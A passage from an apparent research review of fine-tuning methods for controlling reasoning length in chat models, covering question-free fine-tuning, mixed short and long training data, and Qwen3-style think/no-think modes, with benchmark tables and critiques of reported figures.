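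The test could begin without any training, by prefilling the fine-tuned model's responses to GSM8K questions with the original model's first sentence. This would also test the conjecture about opening words. If the fine-tuned model finished briefly and about as accurately as the original, the short style would still be available but no longer chosen. If it didn't, it could be trained on short responses that the original model had written to requests unrelated to mathematics, measuring response length, accuracy and reflection words after 1, 5 and 20 updates. Mathematical examples would be excluded because the model might learn from them to write short solutions from scratch.

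Even if the chat model recovered quickly, it would need to be compared with a model that has no earlier chat habits, since that model might also learn quickly to be brief. The pretrained Qwen2.5-7B could be used for this, given the same training on s1.1 and then on the same short responses. If the chat model became brief and accurate after far fewer examples than the pretrained one, some of its old default must have survived. If both needed the same number, the chat model's quick recovery would be little evidence of that.

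The researchers would also have to check that the model could still solve AIME problems afterwards. In Sheikh's main experiment, reasoning was still robust after about three passes over the same solutions but fragile after about eight. Liu and colleagues make six passes, which is between those two figures, so a few updates on short responses might restore the default of answering briefly but also suppress the long reasoning that the fine-tuning was meant to teach.

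## Training on the long responses without their questions

Question-free fine-tuning (QFFT) aims to leave the short default intact, so that developers have nothing to restore afterwards. Liu and colleagues train a chat model on the long responses alone. The model is meant to keep answering easy questions briefly, but also to learn to check and revise its work when a brief attempt goes wrong. It isn't obvious that a model can learn this from solutions to problems it never sees.

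### What stays in the training text

The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{QFFT}}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P_\theta(r_t \mid r_{<t})$$

This is the SFT loss, averaged over the tokens, without conditioning on the question $q$. The model predicts each token of the response only from the earlier tokens of that response.

In QFFT, Liu and colleagues delete the question and the system prefixes from each example, so the text starts with the first words of R1's reasoning. The responses, the learning rate and the number of passes are the same as in SFT. An and colleagues had already used nearly the same loss in 2024, but they kept the marker that opens the reply, so their models could learn what a reply should look like. Without that marker, a model trained by QFFT may learn only what a certain kind of text looks like.

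Liu and colleagues interpret QFFT in two ways. In the first, it is SFT with every question left empty. The model learns what to write after an empty question, so it should still answer a real question briefly, as it did before. In the second, QFFT is continued pre-training, which is further training on plain documents. The loss covers every token, and nothing separates a request from a reply. On this view, the model gets better at long reasoning in general, just as it might get better at chemistry by training on chemistry papers.

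The two readings lead to opposite predictions if taken literally. If the model only learns how to answer an empty question, it might keep its habit of answering real questions briefly, but it shouldn't get better at them. If it learns from the responses as it would from any document, it might improve, but all its answers could change, including the short ones. We can't predict from either reading how often the model will reason at length.

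### A mistake in the coffee-shop problem

The paper's main example, the morning-walk problem, is the first question in Art of Problem Solving's *2024 AIME I Problems*. Aya walks 9 kilometres every morning and then spends $t$ minutes in a coffee shop. The walk and the coffee take 4 hours in total if she walks at $s$ kilometres per hour, and 2 hours and 24 minutes if she walks at $s + 2$ kilometres per hour. The solver must find how many minutes they take at $s + \tfrac{1}{2}$ kilometres per hour.

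Subtracting one total from the other removes the coffee:

$$\frac{9}{s} - \frac{9}{s+2} = 1.6 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad 8s^2 + 16s - 90 = 0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad s = 2.5$$

At 2.5 kilometres per hour the walk takes 3.6 hours, which leaves 24 minutes for coffee. At 3 kilometres per hour it takes 3 hours, so the answer is 204 minutes.

The QFFT model starts in the usual short style, converting the times to hours and setting up the two scenarios. It then gives the quadratic a middle coefficient of 11 instead of 16, and adds 121 and 2,880 to get 2,991 instead of 3,001. After finding that the square root of 2,991 isn't a whole number, it writes that this suggests a calculation error. From there, one sentence after another begins with "wait". The model rechecks the quadratic, considers whether there is any real solution, goes back to the original equations and eventually reaches 204.

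Liu and colleagues want the method to work this way, with long reasoning starting only once the short attempt seems to be going wrong. But the warning sign here was unusually clear. Competition problems tend to have neat solutions, so an awkward square root suggests a mistake. A mistake that produced a whole number might have gone unnoticed.

### Accuracy and length in mathematics

Liu and colleagues compared SFT and QFFT on the same three datasets, s1.1, LIMO and Bespoke-Stratos, using the 7B and 32B Qwen2.5 chat models (only the 7B for Bespoke-Stratos). They sampled 16 responses of up to 32,768 tokens to each test question and averaged the results. They repeated the comparison on Phi-4-mini. Each cell below gives the SFT result, then the QFFT result.

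| Model, data | GSM8K: accuracy (%) | GSM8K: tokens | MATH500: accuracy (%) | MATH500: tokens | AIME25: accuracy (%) | AIME25: tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, s1.1 | 90.6 → 91.0 | 1.7K → 0.4K | 80.8 → 80.2 | 5.3K → 2.8K | 18.2 → 17.2 | 17.7K → 12.8K |
| 7B, LIMO | 88.2 → 88.0 | 1.8K → 0.7K | 80.4 → 80.6 | 5.8K → 4.1K | 16.8 → 17.2 | 17.1K → 15.6K |
| 7B, Bespoke-Stratos | 91.0 → 90.4 | 1.4K → 0.4K | 81.6 → 81.4 | 5.7K → 2.2K | 19.8 → 18.3 | 13.8K → 9.7K |
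| 32B, s1.1 | 92.8 → 93.6 | 2.1K → 0.6K | 93.1 → 92.2 | 4.1K → 2.4K | 48.6 → 46.8 | 16.2K → 12.9K |
| 32B, LIMO | 91.2 → 92.6 | 1.9K → 0.8K | 93.0 → 92.6 | 3.9K → 2.9K | 45.8 → 45.0 | 13.2K → 12.5K |
| Phi-4-mini, s1.1 | 88.6 → 88.9 | 2.4K → 0.9K | 69.8 → 69.7 | 5.3K → 2.8K | 9.7 → 10.2 | 15.8K → 12.8K |
| Phi-4-mini, LIMO | 88.1 → 88.0 | 1.7K → 0.6K | 67.2 → 66.9 | 5.2K → 3.7K | 8.3 → 9.1 | 16.1K → 12.5K |

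QFFT shortens the responses in every comparison and hardly changes the accuracy. With s1.1 at 7B, the model uses about a quarter as many tokens on GSM8K and gets slightly more answers right. Its one-point loss on AIME25 amounts to about five of 480 responses, which is well within the noise. The Phi-4-mini results show that the effect isn't peculiar to Qwen models. (Three of its six lengths for s1.1 are identical to Qwen's, which may be a coincidence.)

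The other three benchmarks are the 2023 AMC, the 2024 AIME, and Minerva, a set of undergraduate science and mathematics problems. Across all six benchmarks, the 7B Qwen models trained with QFFT beat their SFT counterparts in 8 comparisons, lose in 9 and tie in 1. The 32B QFFT models lose 10 of 12 comparisons, by about one point on average, and win only on GSM8K. QFFT therefore probably lowers the larger model's accuracy slightly on harder problems.

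The 32B models also learn to solve hard problems when trained without the questions. On the 2024 AIME, Ye and colleagues measured 16.5% for the original Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. After QFFT, it scores 56.7% with s1.1 and 54.6% with LIMO, compared with 56.9% and 56.7% after SFT. QFFT therefore achieves about 95% or more of the improvement from SFT.

QFFT only partly preserves the model's habit of answering briefly. Fan and colleagues found that the original 32B model used 246 tokens per GSM8K answer, and that it used 600 to 800 after QFFT. This is a big improvement on SFT, but still more than twice the original length. If the QFFT model's long answers run to about 2,100 tokens, like the SFT model's, an average of 600 would mean that roughly one answer in five is long.

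### What "more than 50%" means

In their NeurIPS abstract, Liu and colleagues say that QFFT reduces average response length by more than 50%, but the figure depends on how one averages. For s1.1 at 7B, QFFT saves 76.5%, 47.2% and 27.7% of tokens on the three main benchmarks, an average of 50.5%. But the average response falls from 8,200 tokens to 5,300, a saving of 35%. The second figure is lower because AIME25, where QFFT saves the smallest share, accounts for 72% of the tokens in the SFT average.

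| Model, data | Average of the three percentage savings | Saving in average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 7B, s1.1 | 50.5% | 35% |
| 7B, LIMO | 33.1% | 17% |
| 7B, Bespoke-Stratos | 54.2% | 41% |
| 32B, s1.1 | 44.4% | 29% |
| 32B, LIMO | 29.6% | 15% |

Only two of the five runs show a saving above 50% by the first method, and none does by the second. The paper's introduction puts the saving at "up to 50%", which is closer to these results.

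With s1.1 at 7B, QFFT saves about 1,300 tokens on a GSM8K problem, 2,500 on MATH500 and 4,900 on AIME25. At 50 tokens a second, a user would wait 8 seconds instead of 34 for a GSM8K answer, and a little over four minutes instead of nearly six for an AIME25 answer. A service would save 66% of its tokens if it received 90 GSM8K-like questions for every nine from MATH500 and one from AIME25, but 28% if it received only AIME problems.

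### When the model switches to long reasoning

Most of the saving comes from answers that stay short, so it matters whether the model switches to long reasoning on the questions that need it. On MATH500, Liu and colleagues found long reasoning in 7.41% of the QFFT model's responses to the easiest questions and 51.12% of its responses to the hardest. RAK, a score for how well reasoning style matches difficulty, also rises from near 0 to between 27 and 48 in the main Qwen runs.

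Some of this trend could arise without any sensitivity to difficulty, because a solution with more steps has more chances to contain a "wait". But if every step carried the same chance, the hardest questions would need about nine times as many steps as the easiest:

$$\frac{\log(1-0.5112)}{\log(1-0.0741)} \approx 9.3$$

That seems like too many. In Fan and colleagues' tests, the original 32B model's answers differed in length by a factor of only 4.5, even between GSM8K and MATH500. So a step in a hard problem is probably more likely to trigger long reasoning than a step in an easy one.

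To find out why the model switches, Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o classify the behaviour at the first "wait" in each long response, using the two sentences before and after it. GPT-4o classified about 53% as verification, 26% as backtracking, and the rest as setting subgoals or working backwards from the desired result. Backtracking became more common as the questions got harder. Liu's team concludes that errors and uncertainty trigger most of the long reasoning.

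The labels are weaker evidence than that, because they describe what the model does when it switches, not what made it switch. In one of the paper's examples of verification, the model finds the median of a list whose two middle values are both 29. It gets 29, works it out a second way, and then writes "wait" and double-checks the list, even though it had made no mistake. Backtracking is better evidence of a detected error, but it accounts for only about a quarter of the cases.

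Some of the checking may not need a trigger. Hewitt and colleagues combined the pretrained Llama-2-7B with three handwritten rules, which gradually raised the probability of ending the response, penalized repetition and changed the probabilities of 15 tokens by fixed amounts. This increased its win rate against an instruction-tuned model from 2.4% to 24.4%. If such crude changes can make a model answer requests, a general rise in the probability of "wait" might produce a fair amount of checking, useful or not.

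QFFT also assumes that a model trained on doubts and corrections only within R1's long responses will react to mistakes in its own short solutions. Liu and colleagues tested this with ProcessBench, a collection of solutions with each step labeled correct or incorrect. They had DeepSeek's 7B distilled model continue from partial solutions. It reflected in 42.6% of cases when the steps so far were correct and in 71.2% when they contained an error.

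The difference is substantial, but DeepSeek trained that model on questions paired with responses, and on far more data than s1.1 contains, so this result can't show that a model trained by QFFT reacts to errors in the same way. Liu and colleagues also don't say whether the correct and faulty solutions came from equally hard problems. If the faulty ones came from harder problems, the model may have been reacting partly to difficulty.

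Reflection is also a rather poor error detector at these rates. If one partial solution in five contained an error, about 70% of the model's reflections would follow correct work, and the model would still miss 29% of the errors. Running the same test on the four QFFT models that Liu and colleagues released would show whether those models do better.

In another analysis, Liu and colleagues divided the MATH500 questions by whether the 32B QFFT model answered them briefly or at length. On those it answered briefly, it was slightly more accurate than the original chat model, and on those it answered at length, it was about as accurate as the SFT model. The first comparison is somewhat biased in QFFT's favour. If the model tends to stay brief when its attempt is going well, the brief group contains a disproportionate number of its correct answers.

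### Whether the skill lies in the response

Liu and colleagues expected long reasoning to be learnable without questions because earlier work had located the skill in the structure of the responses. One of their two sources is Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, who found that the structure of a long response matters a great deal for learning, while the content of individual steps matters very little. Training on wrong answers hardly reduced performance, and neither did removing reasoning keywords. (The second result is also a warning about counting "wait", since a model may reason at length without the usual words.)

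Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026) report the most thorough test so far in *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*. They propose what they call the behavioural hypothesis, which says that distillation mainly teaches a model how to organize a solution using knowledge it already has, and that the facts in the solutions matter less. They support it with three experiments.

1. **Wrong answers.** Qwen3-4B wrote 16 solutions to each of 3,000 mathematics problems, of which 22,222 were right and 25,778 wrong. Models trained only on the wrong ones reached 97.7% of the accuracy of those trained only on the right ones, and made 94.7% of the improvement.
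2. **Few questions.** Training on solutions to 500 problems, with 128 attempts at each before filtering, worked as well as training on 16,000 problems with four attempts at each.
3. **Problems already solved.** The researchers kept only problems that the starting model had solved in at least seven of eight attempts, which left 444 for one model and 643 for another. Training on solutions to these helped about as much as training on 3,000 random problems.

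The third result suggests that the makers of s1.1 and LIMO may not have needed to remove the easy questions.

Yu and colleagues also tested models on the problems used in training. After training on wrong solutions, Qwen3-4B-Base improved by 21.5 percentage points on those same problems, compared with 23.3 for the version trained on correct solutions. The model seems to have learned a way of working, since it should have repeated the wrong answers if SFT had mainly stored a mapping from each question to its response. This counts against a literal reading of Override, in which particular questions become tied to particular long responses. But the model trained on an average of eight or nine different wrong solutions per problem, with only three passes over them, so they would have been harder to memorize than the single responses that Liu's SFT models trained on six times.

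These results don't show that nonsense would work as well, because the wrong solutions came from a competent teacher and many contain only a small slip, such as starting a product at the wrong index. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the only chat model in the main comparison, also did worse than the rest. With the standard loss, it improved only 79% as much when trained on wrong answers as when trained on correct ones.

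The other limit is that the headline figures are mostly about thorough, direct solutions. In the main experiments Qwen3-4B had its thinking mode switched off, and its solutions averaged 1,337 tokens. Words such as "wait" and "alternatively" are prominent only in a separate dataset of thinking-mode responses, which averaged 9,062 tokens. The wrong-answer result still holds up fairly well with those responses. Qwen3-4B-Base scored 44.4% after training on wrong answers and 46.5% after training on correct ones.

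Yu and colleagues also compared training on the two kinds of response with training on simple worked solutions from another dataset. For Qwen3-4B-Base with the standard loss, the results were:

| Training responses (average tokens) | MATH: accuracy | MATH: tokens | AIME 2024: accuracy | AIME 2024: tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple solutions (426) | 49.7% | 442 | 3.3% | 763 |
| Qwen3-4B, thinking off (1,337) | 76.4% | 878 | 12.3% | 2,575 |
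| Qwen3-4B, thinking on (9,062) | 71.9% | 8,282 | 24.4% | 19,349 |

Training on the thinking-mode responses doubled the score on the AIME. On MATH, it made the answers nine times longer and slightly less accurate. The teacher and the method of collecting questions were the same in the last two rows, so the style of the responses probably made the difference.

The same study tried a loss that uses $-p$ in place of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability of the training token. This loss raises the scores of unlikely tokens much less strongly. In the earlier toy example, where "wait" had a probability of 0.01, the upward push on its score would fall from 0.99 to about 0.01. The loss did not reliably keep answers short after training on the thinking-mode responses. It shortened Qwen3-4B-Base's answers on MATH from 8,282 tokens to 3,231 but halved the AIME score, while Qwen2.5-7B's answers grew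 from 7,673 tokens to 29,950. Yu and colleagues suggest that the model had failed to learn some difficult transitions, including when to stop.

Other studies also found that models can learn reasoning from responses with wrong answers. In *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision* (2025), a 7B mathematics model improved from 30.7% to 43.8% after training only on incorrect solutions from a much smaller teacher. *Shape of Thought* (2025) reports that incorrect solutions from a stronger model can be better training material than correct ones written by people, perhaps because they are closer to what the student would write.

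*Hint Tuning* (2026) adds a reason to keep the wrong answers. Of its 1,000 responses, 421 were correct, and discarding the rest removed most of the long explorations of hard problems. The model trained on all the responses adjusted the length of its answers to the difficulty of the problem, while the one trained on only the correct ones mostly didn't.

*Beyond Semantics* (2025) trained small models from scratch on formal problems. Models trained on intermediate steps unrelated to the problem did about as well as those trained on relevant steps, and better on unfamiliar kinds of task. SFT on mismatched LIMO pairs collapsed, but in those pairs the final answers also belonged to other questions.

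How the teacher arrived at a response still matters. *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that showing the teacher the correct answer before it writes its solution lowers the student's MATH500 score by 16.2 points. Most of the drop comes from solutions that state the answer early and then justify it. Telling the teacher to derive the answer first recovers about two thirds of the drop. This fits the behavioural hypothesis, since these solutions have correct answers but show the student a bad way of working.

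These results show that a model can learn long reasoning even when the answers are wrong or the questions are few or easy. They don't show that the questions can be left out, because Yu and colleagues kept the question in every training example. The direct evidence that a chat model can learn long reasoning without questions is still QFFT's accuracy on hard problems, especially at the 32B size.

When Liu and colleagues trained on 100 responses to ten questions, QFFT was consistently more accurate than SFT on MATH500. QFFT may have damaged the model less rather than taught it more, since the original 7B model already solved about 74% of MATH500 problems in Bespoke Labs' tests.

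### Hard problems still get too much reasoning

If a model learns its reasoning skill from the responses, it can also learn bad habits from them. *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy* (2026) describes a Qwen3-8B model that picked up R1's frequent switches between approaches, which may keep it from reaching the right solution. QFFT uses the same responses, so nothing in the method makes the reasoning efficient once the model starts reasoning at length. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the model still overthinks on the AIME. With LIMO at 32B, QFFT saves only 5% of the tokens on AIME25.

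Methods that shorten long reasoning address this part of the problem. Liu and colleagues applied four of them to the 7B model they had trained on LIMO by SFT. One was further SFT on the model's own shortest correct responses. Two others, DPO and SimPO, trained the model to prefer the shortest correct response over the longest. The fourth, O1-Pruner, used reinforcement learning to reward shorter responses while aiming to preserve accuracy.

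| Method | Average accuracy | Average tokens | GSM8K: tokens | AIME25: tokens | AIME25: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on LIMO | 61.8% | 8.5K | 1.8K | 17.8K | 16.8% |
| then SFT on shortest | 61.7% | 7.8K | 1.2K | 17.3K | 17.9% |
| then DPO | 62.2% | 8.0K | 1.6K | 17.1K | 17.3% |
| then SimPO | 59.0% | 4.4K | 1.2K | 8.8K | 14.0% |
| then O1-Pruner | 61.0% | 5.4K | 0.8K | 12.2K | 14.2% |
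| QFFT on LIMO | 61.9% | 6.9K | 0.7K | 15.6K | 17.2% |
| then SimPO | 62.3% | 5.8K | 0.5K | 13.6K | 17.7% |

QFFT gives shorter answers than the other single methods on GSM8K, while SimPO and O1-Pruner save many more tokens on AIME25 but lose some accuracy there. Liu and colleagues rank QFFT first among the single methods, with a score in which a 1% relative drop in accuracy cancels out a 10% saving in tokens. The ranking therefore depends heavily on small differences in accuracy. O1-Pruner's three-point deficit on AIME25 is about 14 responses out of 480. With the 32B model, O1-Pruner's accuracy falls much more, from 45.8% to 29.2%. The printed score of −136.9 for that result looks like an error, since the formula gives about −32.

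Combining QFFT with SimPO gives the best result in the table, saving tokens on every benchmark with no loss of accuracy on average. QFFT seems to be most useful for avoiding long reasoning on easy questions, and another method can then shorten the long reasoning that remains.

### Untested models and missing replications

QFFT might also make models worse at following instructions, which mathematics tests don't measure. An and colleagues checked how many of the requirements in a detailed prompt their models met, such as how many items to list and where to put the keywords. Llama-3.1-8B met 77% after training on pairs and 69% after training on responses alone. They started from pretrained models, which still had to learn to follow instructions. A chat model has already had that training, and Liu's QFFT models did better than the SFT ones on the non-mathematical exams. But nobody has reported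 An's instruction-following test for QFFT.

The main experiments also use chat models from 2024 that reason briefly by default. Many newer models are already trained to reason at length when they are released, so QFFT would have a different default to preserve.

No other group seems to have published a replication of QFFT. The survey *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* lists it among unconventional fine-tuning methods but adds no new test. Liu and colleagues' first code release, in June 2025, did not yet include the evaluation code, but the models and training data were available. The s1.1 and LIMO datasets are small enough that another group could repeat the 7B comparison with little compute.

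## Training on both short and long responses

Question-free fine-tuning (QFFT) preserves the model's habit of answering briefly by leaving the questions out of training. A more obvious approach keeps the questions and adds short responses, since s1.1 and LIMO contain none. The model then has to learn to judge from the question which kind of response to give, or the developer has to tell it by putting a different marker in the prompt for each style.

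### What a mixture can teach

Suppose a training set pairs every question with one long response and one short one, using the same prompt for both. In the two-mode mixture, where $\pi(x)$ is the probability of the long mode, training then pushes $\pi(x)$ toward 0.5, the value that maximizes $\log \pi(x) + \log(1-\pi(x))$. A model that fitted such data perfectly would choose the long mode half the time on every question, easy or hard, and its RAK would be 0.

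For the model to learn when to use each style, the style has to depend on something in the prompt. If easy questions always come with short responses and hard ones with long responses, the model can learn to match style to difficulty. If a marker $m$ accompanies each style, the probability of a long response becomes $\pi(x, m)$. Ideally it is 1 with the think marker and 0 with the no-think marker, whatever the question. Markers don't teach the model to recognize easy questions, so whoever writes the prompt has to judge the difficulty.

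### Long responses rewritten as short ones

In *Long-Short Chain-of-Thought Mixture Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025), Yu, Yuan and colleagues (not the team behind the behavioural hypothesis) combined the long responses in s1.1 with shorter versions. They instructed Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to shorten each response by removing redundant tokens while keeping the original steps, including the checks. Sixteen responses were too long to process, which left 984 shortened ones. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on these and the 1,000 originals, with fewer passes over the data so that the total number of examples matched ordinary training on s1.1.

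The training prompts contain labels, although the mixture is sometimes described as unlabelled. They specify a "detailed" thinking process for long responses and a "brief" one for short responses. The test prompts specify an "appropriate" process, between detailed and brief, wording that does not appear in training. The table gives accuracy and average length, with length apparently measured in characters rather than tokens.

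| Training data | Test prompt | MATH500 | AIME 2024 | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long only | – | 92.4%, 12,351 | 53.3%, 53,456 | 59.1%, 56,041 |
| Mixture | Appropriate | 94.6%, 8,649 | 60.0%, 40,251 | 61.1%, 21,996 |
| Mixture | Detailed | 92.6%, – | 56.7%, 53,107 | 62.1%, 41,763 |
| Mixture | Brief | 81.0%, 2,964 | 20.0%, 4,490 | 52.0%, 4,125 |
| Short only | – | 82.6%, 3,206 | 16.7%, 6,646 | 49.0%, 3,962 |

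(The table omits one length, 1,162 for the detailed prompt on MATH500. It is shorter than the length for the brief prompt, so it is probably a misprint.)

Yu and colleagues report that the mixture cut average response length by 47.61% and raised accuracy by 2.3 points. Both averages weight each benchmark by its number of questions. GPQA-Diamond has 27% of the questions but accounts for three quarters of the reduction in length. Responses became 61% shorter on GPQA-Diamond, 30% shorter on MATH500 and 25% shorter on the AIME. The accuracy gains are about as large as the spread the team reports between runs, so the safer conclusion is only that accuracy didn't fall.

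Much of the saving also comes from the test prompt. When prompted for detailed thinking, the mixture model writes as much on the AIME as the model trained only on long responses, and when prompted for brief thinking, it behaves much like the model trained only on short ones. So the model learned both styles and follows the prompt's label, writing responses of intermediate length when the label falls in between.

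This is weak evidence about the original default, because the rewritten responses still contain checks, which makes them condensed long reasoning rather than short reasoning. Condensing too much also hurts accuracy. When the team asked for the shortest possible version, the resulting model scored only 33.3% on the AIME. Yu and colleagues didn't test easy questions, such as those in GSM8K, or a prompt that leaves the length open.

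### Short answers for easy questions

Liu and colleagues used a mixture without labels as a baseline for QFFT. They combined 850 hard questions, each with a long response from R1, and 850 easy questions, each with a short response from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. Their appendix defines a hard question as one from s1.1 that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct failed to solve. The easy ones are s1.1 questions that it solved, plus a random selection from GSM8K's training set. (Their main text says instead that the hard questions came from LIMO.)

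After training on this mixture, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct averaged 62.5% accuracy and 7,800 tokens over GSM8K, MATH500 and AIME25. It was slightly more accurate than the model trained on LIMO alone and used 8% fewer tokens. Its responses were half as long on GSM8K, at 900 tokens, about a fifth shorter on MATH500, and almost the same length on AIME25. The model saved tokens on easy questions and kept its long reasoning on hard ones, which is roughly what one would want.

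But the mixture may have taught the model to recognize GSM8K rather than easy questions in general, since most of its easy questions came from that dataset. The model's GSM8K answers also still averaged 900 tokens. If brief answers take about 250 tokens and long ones about 1,700, nearly half of them were still long. Liu and colleagues don't report a RAK score for this model, which would have helped to settle the matter.

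QFFT on LIMO gave shorter answers than training on both short and long responses, with similar accuracy. If the appendix is right about the source of the hard questions, the fairer comparison is with QFFT on s1.1, which averaged only 5,300 tokens. However, the mixed training was a baseline in a paper about another method, tested with one set of questions and one ratio of easy to hard. Nobody has tried as hard to improve it as to improve hybrid models.

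### Compact reasoning for every question

Another option is to leave out the long responses altogether. Choi, Kwon and Lee (2025), in *CAC-CoT*, had Google's Gemini-2.0-Flash write solutions that use a fixed set of phrases to express doubt or confidence. The prompt also set a limit on length and told Gemini to stop checking once it had reached the same answer more than once. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 1,391 of these compact solutions, then tested it on S1-Bench, a collection of questions that need hardly any reasoning. These are the average lengths on the English questions, in tokens:

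| Model | All questions | Knowledge questions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 43 | 48 |
| Trained on compact solutions | 286 | 256 |
| Trained on Bespoke-Stratos | 881 | 831 |
| Trained on s1.1 | 1,138 | 849 |
| Trained on LIMO | 1,140 | 975 |

Fine-tuning on the compact solutions produced much shorter answers than fine-tuning on the usual datasets, but they were still more than six times as long as the original model's. Even a fairly brief new style can therefore displace the default.

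The last column also helps with premise 2, because it shows results outside mathematics. LIMO contains only maths problems, yet the model trained on it wrote 20 times as much as the original model when answering simple knowledge questions. So the habit of answering at length spreads to other subjects, at least in 7B models trained on small datasets.

Some of the extra tokens helped. The original model answered 78% of the English questions correctly, while the fine-tuned models, apart from the LIMO one, got about 99% of their readable answers right. Choi and colleagues graded the original model's format more leniently, so the comparison isn't exact. The compact model is weaker on harder problems. It scored about 85% on GSM8K, a few points below the 7B models of Liu and colleagues.

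### How Qwen3 combines two modes

The best-known labelled mixture is from Qwen3 (*Qwen3 Technical Report*, 2025). The Qwen team first trained the model to reason at length. In a later stage, called thinking-mode fusion, they fine-tuned it on responses with and without thinking. A flag in the user's message or the system prompt indicates which kind the model should produce. The examples without thinking still contain an empty thinking block.

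Some of Qwen3's thinking examples have no flag because the team wanted the model to think by default. Qwen3 therefore doesn't keep short answers as its default, but it can give them when asked.

According to *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026), only the two flagship models went through fusion directly, and the smaller models learned both modes from them. Software can also enforce the no-think mode by prefilling the empty thinking block. Fusion also enabled the model to answer from an unfinished chain of thought, without specific training to do so, so a developer can cut the thinking off at a chosen number of tokens.

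### Leakage into the no-think mode

A hybrid model can still reason at length in no-think mode, which Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) call leakage in *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking*. They found a mild form of it in Qwen3-8B, whose no-think answers averaged 958 tokens on MATH500 and 4,062 on the 2024 AIME, compared with 703 and 1,729 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Qwen3-8B also sometimes wrote "wait" outside its empty thinking block, while Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct never did. However, Qwen3-8B was much more accurate and the two models were trained differently, so some of the extra length may reflect fuller solutions.

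They also used a language model as a judge, which found reasoning in 92% to 100% of the no-think answers from three Qwen3 models. Those percentages overstate the problem. Qwen3-4B wrote 210 reflection words across what seem to be 5,000 MATH500 answers, so at least 95% of the answers contained none, yet the judge found reasoning in all of them. It was evidently counting something besides reflection words.

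A controlled experiment gives stronger evidence. Wang and colleagues took 80,000 examples from a set of maths problems that have both long responses from R1 and short solutions from an older dataset, NuminaMath. They fine-tuned one copy of Qwen2.5-7B on long responses, one on short responses, and one on a mixture of about five long to four short. The results on MATH500 were:

| Training data | Mode | Accuracy | Average tokens | Reflection words in total |
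|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long only | Think | 86.7% | 4,341 | 99,149 |
| Mixture | Think | 86.1% | 4,539 | 105,655 |
| Mixture | No-think | 77.4% | 2,971 | 64,622 |
| Short only | No-think | 53.1% | 430 | 0 |

The hybrid model's think mode is almost identical to the model trained only on long responses. But its no-think mode uses nearly seven times as many tokens as the model trained only on short responses, and its answers contain about 13 reflection words each. It is also 24 points more accurate than that model, so the leaked reasoning helps it solve problems even though the user asked it not to reason.

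The text gives the starting model for these figures as the pretrained Qwen2.5-7B, but the table's caption gives it as the chat version. Another hybrid model in the same paper, trained on 80,000 examples in the same proportions, averaged only 1,086 tokens in no-think mode. If the model that leaked more started from the pretrained version, it had no habit of answering chat prompts briefly, which might explain the difference. The AIME results printed alongside these figures show almost no leakage, but they match those of a different model and are probably a copying error.

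### What reduces leakage

Wang and colleagues then varied how they trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The table shows the average length of its no-think answers on MATH500, with accuracy in brackets. Paired data has both a long and a short response to each question, while unpaired data uses different questions for the long and short responses. Two-phase training starts with long responses only and then moves to the mixture, as Qwen3's training did.

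| Training examples | Paired | Unpaired | Two-phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 2,214 (60.1%) | 1,598 (54.3%) | 870 (47.3%) |
| 40,000 | 1,438 (62.1%) | 943 (61.8%) | 799 (43.5%) |
| 80,000 | 1,086 (63.2%) | 885 (56.1%) | 640 (51.9%) |
| 140,000 | 776 (63.9%) | – | 586 (63.6%) |

With more data, answer length in the first column falls by almost two thirds and accuracy rises slightly. More data helps much less outside mathematics. On GPQA, the no-think answers only shrank from 5,503 tokens to 4,583, while the original chat model used 977.

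Unpaired data also shortens the answers. This is a little surprising, because in paired data only the marker distinguishes long examples from short ones, which should make the model rely on it. One possible reason is that an unpaired set of the same size contains about twice as many different questions. The shorter answers were six or seven points less accurate, except at 40,000 examples. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, unpairing the data hardly changed the length.

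Two-phase training has the largest effect on length, but with fewer than 140,000 examples it lowers no-think accuracy by between 11 and 19 points. Think-mode accuracy survives, as Wang and colleagues emphasize, but no-think mode isn't much use if its short answers are wrong.

Raising the share of short examples shortens no-think responses, but only up to a point. With 80,000 examples in total, going from roughly equal numbers to two short examples for each long one cut the no-think length from 1,086 tokens to 761. Going to four to one brought no further improvement. Because the total was fixed, adding short examples also meant using fewer long ones, and think-mode accuracy on the 2024 AIME fell from 27.7% to 20.6%.

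Their final recipe uses two-phase training on 140,000 examples. The data are paired because unpaired data would use each question only once, leaving fewer examples. Compared with mixed training on 80,000 examples, the recipe cuts the no-think length on MATH500 from 1,085 tokens to 585 and the number of reflection words from 5,917 to 522 (1,535 in a second evaluation). Accuracy stays at about 63%. More than half of the reduction in length comes from the extra data, since mixed training on 140,000 examples already cuts the length to 776 tokens.

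### A new short style instead of the old one

The recipe's no-think answers are about as long as those of the original Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (585 tokens versus 609). But the original got 75.0% of MATH500 right, and none of the models in the table above comes within 10 points of that. So these models replaced their old way of answering briefly with a less accurate one learned from the NuminaMath solutions.

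The difference is larger on other subjects. On the science and mathematics questions of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, the recipe cut no-think responses from 2,014 tokens to 957, but accuracy dropped from 81.0% to 60.6%, below the original model's 66.3%. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, the original Qwen model answered in 17 tokens on average and got 69.0% right, while the recipe's no-think mode used 736 tokens and got 56.5% right. The marker may limit long reasoning on problems like those in training, but it doesn't restore the original model's behaviour elsewhere.

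A developer could choose better short examples, since their content may matter as much as the marker. In a later experiment by the same group, a hybrid model scored 80.8% on MATH500 in no-think mode after training on short answers from a much larger Qwen3 model. Training on more heavily condensed answers instead lowered that score to 64.3% and the AIME score from 40.0% to 3.3%.

### Why a marker protects the short mode only partly

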